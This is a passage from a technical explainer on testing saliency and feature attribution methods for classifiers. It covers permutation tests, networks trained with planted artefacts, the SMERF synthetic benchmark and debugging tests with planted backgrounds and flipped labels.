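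Testing every pixel takes a lot of computation. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if the labels affected none of them, about 39 would reach p ≤ 0.05 by chance. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each pixel must reach p ≤ 0.05/784, which requires at least 15,679 permuted-label networks. At the 4.5 minutes per network that Attri and Guth needed on CIFAR-10, training them would take 49 days on one GPU. Dividing the image into 16 regions reduces the number to 319 networks, or about a day.

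As a shortcut, Altmann and colleagues fit a normal, lognormal or gamma distribution to the shuffled importances and read the p-value from the curve. This saves computation only to the extent that the curve's far tail can be trusted. Suppose that 19 shuffled runs give a pixel an average importance of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the true labels give it 4.0. At four standard deviations above the average, a normal curve gives p ≈ 0.00003, which is low enough even for 784 tests. But the average and standard deviation are estimated from only 19 values, and allowing for that uncertainty raises p to about 0.0005, which is too high for 784 tests.

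*Conditional variable importance for random forests* explains that shuffling the outcome tests whether the outcome is independent of all the features at once. We already know that it isn't if a classifier does well on new images. A low p-value for one pixel therefore shows only that its score is higher than memorization alone would produce. The pixel may merely be correlated with another that matters, and the network may not use it.

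### Planting a feature the network must use

To check whether a method finds the features a network uses, researchers need a network for which they already know those features. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) creates one by weakening the original labels and then adding a new feature that predicts them.

With two classes, each image keeps its label with probability r and otherwise receives the other one. Consider a network that recognizes the original class perfectly but ignores the added feature. If it outputs the original class, it is right with probability r, and if it outputs the opposite, it is right with probability 1 − r. Its expected accuracy therefore cannot exceed

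p* = max(r, 1 − r)

A network whose accuracy exceeds p*, the limit without the added feature, must be using that feature. With two classes and r = 0.5, the original image gives no information about the label, so p* is 50%. Without the added feature, this would be the same as training on random labels. With more than two classes, p* is the highest probability with which any class receives any one new label.

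On a small test set, a network could exceed the limit by luck. With r = 0.9 and 200 test images, a network limited to 90% accuracy has a 0.8% chance of scoring 95% or more. At r = 0.5, the chance is about 1 in 10⁴⁴.

The added features were artefacts that might slip into a photo collection: blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noisy pixels, or a watermark. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks from random weights, each on photographs of two similar bird species with r = 0.5. Only one class received the artefact. In 70 of the runs, test accuracy exceeded 95%. For these networks, they measured the share of the total absolute score that fell in the region R where the artefact could appear:

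Attr% = Σ_{i in R} |Eᵢ| / Σᵢ |Eᵢ|

R covers every place where an artefact could appear in either class, because a network can also use an artefact's absence. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, an empty top edge is evidence for the second class.

An accurate map should have an Attr% near 100%, but no method achieved this consistently. Zhou and colleagues also tested two ways of explaining text classifiers on beer reviews with random labels. They changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, so the articles alone predicted the label.

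| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| SHAP | Best on images: 69% on average when the region covered 40% of the image. Rose steadily with accuracy only for watermarks |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME | Never consistently near 100%. Little or no clear rise as the network came to rely on the artefact |
| Attention weights | 10.3% on the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words |
| Rationale models, which select words before classifying | Almost always chose the articles, but also chose uninformative ones when only half of the articles predicted the label |

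SHAP gave 69%, while a map of random scores would have given 40%. The methods also detected a watermark more easily than its absence, so they may mislead users about why a network gave a negative answer.

In another 120 runs, Zhou and colleagues varied r from 0.5 to 1. When r is higher, the network can rely more on the birds themselves. There is then no single correct Attr%, but Shapley values give a lower limit. Let a(·) be the accuracy achievable with a given set of features. The artefact M and the original features O then have the values

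v(M) = ½[a(M) − a(∅) + a(M and O) − a(O)]

v(O) = ½[a(O) − a(∅) + a(M and O) − a(M)]

For a perfect network, a(M) and a(M and O) are both 1, a(∅) is 0.5, and a(O) is at most r. The artefact's share of the total is therefore at least 1.5 − r, or 70% when r = 0.8. SHAP followed the expected decline for watermarks but not for the other artefacts, even though it approximates Shapley values. For watermarks, the gradient stayed within the limit only in images that contained one.

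Demanding 100% may be too strict. High accuracy shows which features decide the label, but other pixels can still move the class score slightly without changing the answer. Suppose that the region covers 2% of the image and each pixel outside it deserves a twentieth of the score of a pixel inside. An accurate map would then have an Attr% of

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 29%

The poor results for large regions are therefore more convincing than those for small ones. Attr% often did not rise during training even though accuracy did, which is also revealing.

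The label test could not have produced this evidence, because it doesn't establish which pixels a network uses. Producing it requires modifying the dataset and training a new network for each artefact, and the result may not carry over to a model trained on the original data. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a method this way before applying it to the model of interest.

### Synthetic images with known rules

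In these photographs, the networks relied on a single artefact. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduced SMERF, a benchmark for networks that combine several objects. Its images are black squares of 64 by 64 pixels, with up to three white objects in random places: a letter, a box of 10 by 10 pixels and a box of 4 by 4 pixels. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, which gives 12 kinds of image.

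The researchers chose a rule, labelled the images by it and trained a small convolutional network. They then checked its accuracy on new images of each kind. Since some kinds differ in only one object, this check shows which objects affect the network's answer. Two of the seven rules were simple, such as "1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0". The other five were complex. In one, the large box determined the label if the small box was present, and the letter determined it if the small box was absent.

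A map counted as correct if more than half of its total score lay on the relevant objects. For the simple rules, every method met this standard on average except the gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and the similar DeconvNet. One version of DeepLIFT was the only method to succeed on every kind of image for both simple rules. For the complex rules, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP only just reached one half on average, and the other methods did worse. No method succeeded on every kind of image for any complex rule, except one version of LRP on one rule.

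The gradient passed both randomization tests in 2018 but failed here even when the network followed simple rules. Integrated gradients, whose 2018 results were inconclusive, was among the best methods, but its maps highlighted nearly every object whichever rule the network followed. A user could not have worked out the rule from them.

The black background probably favours input-multiplied methods, which give black pixels a score of zero. Suppose an image contains only the two boxes, both filled with white, and the large one is relevant. A map of random noise has about 2% of its total score on the large box, which covers 100 of the 4,096 pixels. If we multiply the noise by the image, only the boxes' 116 pixels keep their scores, so the large box's share rises to 86% and the map counts as correct. The ranking of methods therefore depends partly on the background. When Kim and colleagues replaced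 the black with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst results were far below one half, even for the simple rules.

SMERF can show whether a method separates relevant objects from irrelevant ones, which the label test cannot. Its small networks take little compute to train, but its images are so simple that good results on them are weak evidence of how a method would do on photographs. Kim and colleagues regard SMERF scores as a rough upper limit on how well a method would do in practice.

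### Planted backgrounds and wrong labels

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* also planted a known feature. It placed birds in front of a sky and dogs in front of a bamboo forest, and trained a network to tell the animals apart. The network was 97% accurate on backgrounds without animals. For 190 images, the study compared the maps of 15 methods with a mask covering only the background. The SSIM was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 methods. It was below 0.08 for the squared version of SmoothGrad and for VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies under noise.

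With a second mask, all methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and VarGrad scored highest. This mask was weighted by the method's own map of the same background without the animal, so a high score partly reflects how similar the method's two maps are.

Zhou and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They found that a network trained on these images could also reach high accuracy from the animals alone, so a map that highlights the animal might be correct. They rule this out in their own design by weakening the original labels.

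In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues concluded that explanation methods often reveal planted cues that users already suspect but do poorly at revealing unexpected ones. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) reused the planted-cue design to check its own tests of explanation methods. In those tests, a smoothed and squared version of integrated gradients did better than the original.

The 2020 study also showed 54 people a dog classifier's predictions and maps and asked them to judge whether it was ready to sell. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), the median ratings for a sound network were 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For a network that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3. Some participants still recommended this network, although most had noticed that the maps highlighted unexpected parts of the image. Participants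 rejected networks with other faults more firmly, but mainly because the predictions were wrong.

The study's experiment with mislabelled examples, which flipped 10% of the training labels in the set of birds and dogs, is closer to label randomization. It compared an image's map from a network trained with the correct label to its map from a network trained with the wrong one. The SSIM between the two maps ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across the methods. The label test breaks the link between images and labels for the whole dataset, whereas this experiment checks whether a map reveals that one particular label is wrong.

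The result is weaker than it looks because the network may not have learned the wrong labels. Its training accuracy was 93.2% according to the main text and 94.2% according to the appendix. If it fitted all the correctly labelled images, it had memorized only 32% of the flipped labels by the first figure, or 42% by the second. It would still have given the right answer for the other flipped images, and its maps for those should resemble the other network's. The lower end of the SSIM range is also hard to interpret, since gradient maps from networks trained on clothes and on digits had an SSIM of 0.70. A better version would use only images whose wrong label the network had memorized, and would add a seed control.

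Influence functions, a different kind of tool, look more promising for finding wrong labels. They estimate how much each training example affected a network's predictions, including the prediction for that example itself. In the study, if the training images were ranked by their influence on their own predictions, a user would have had to check an average of 11% of them to reach a given mislabelled one, compared with about 50% in random order. The 11% figure is based on only 50 examples, and the approach needs much more testing, according to the study.
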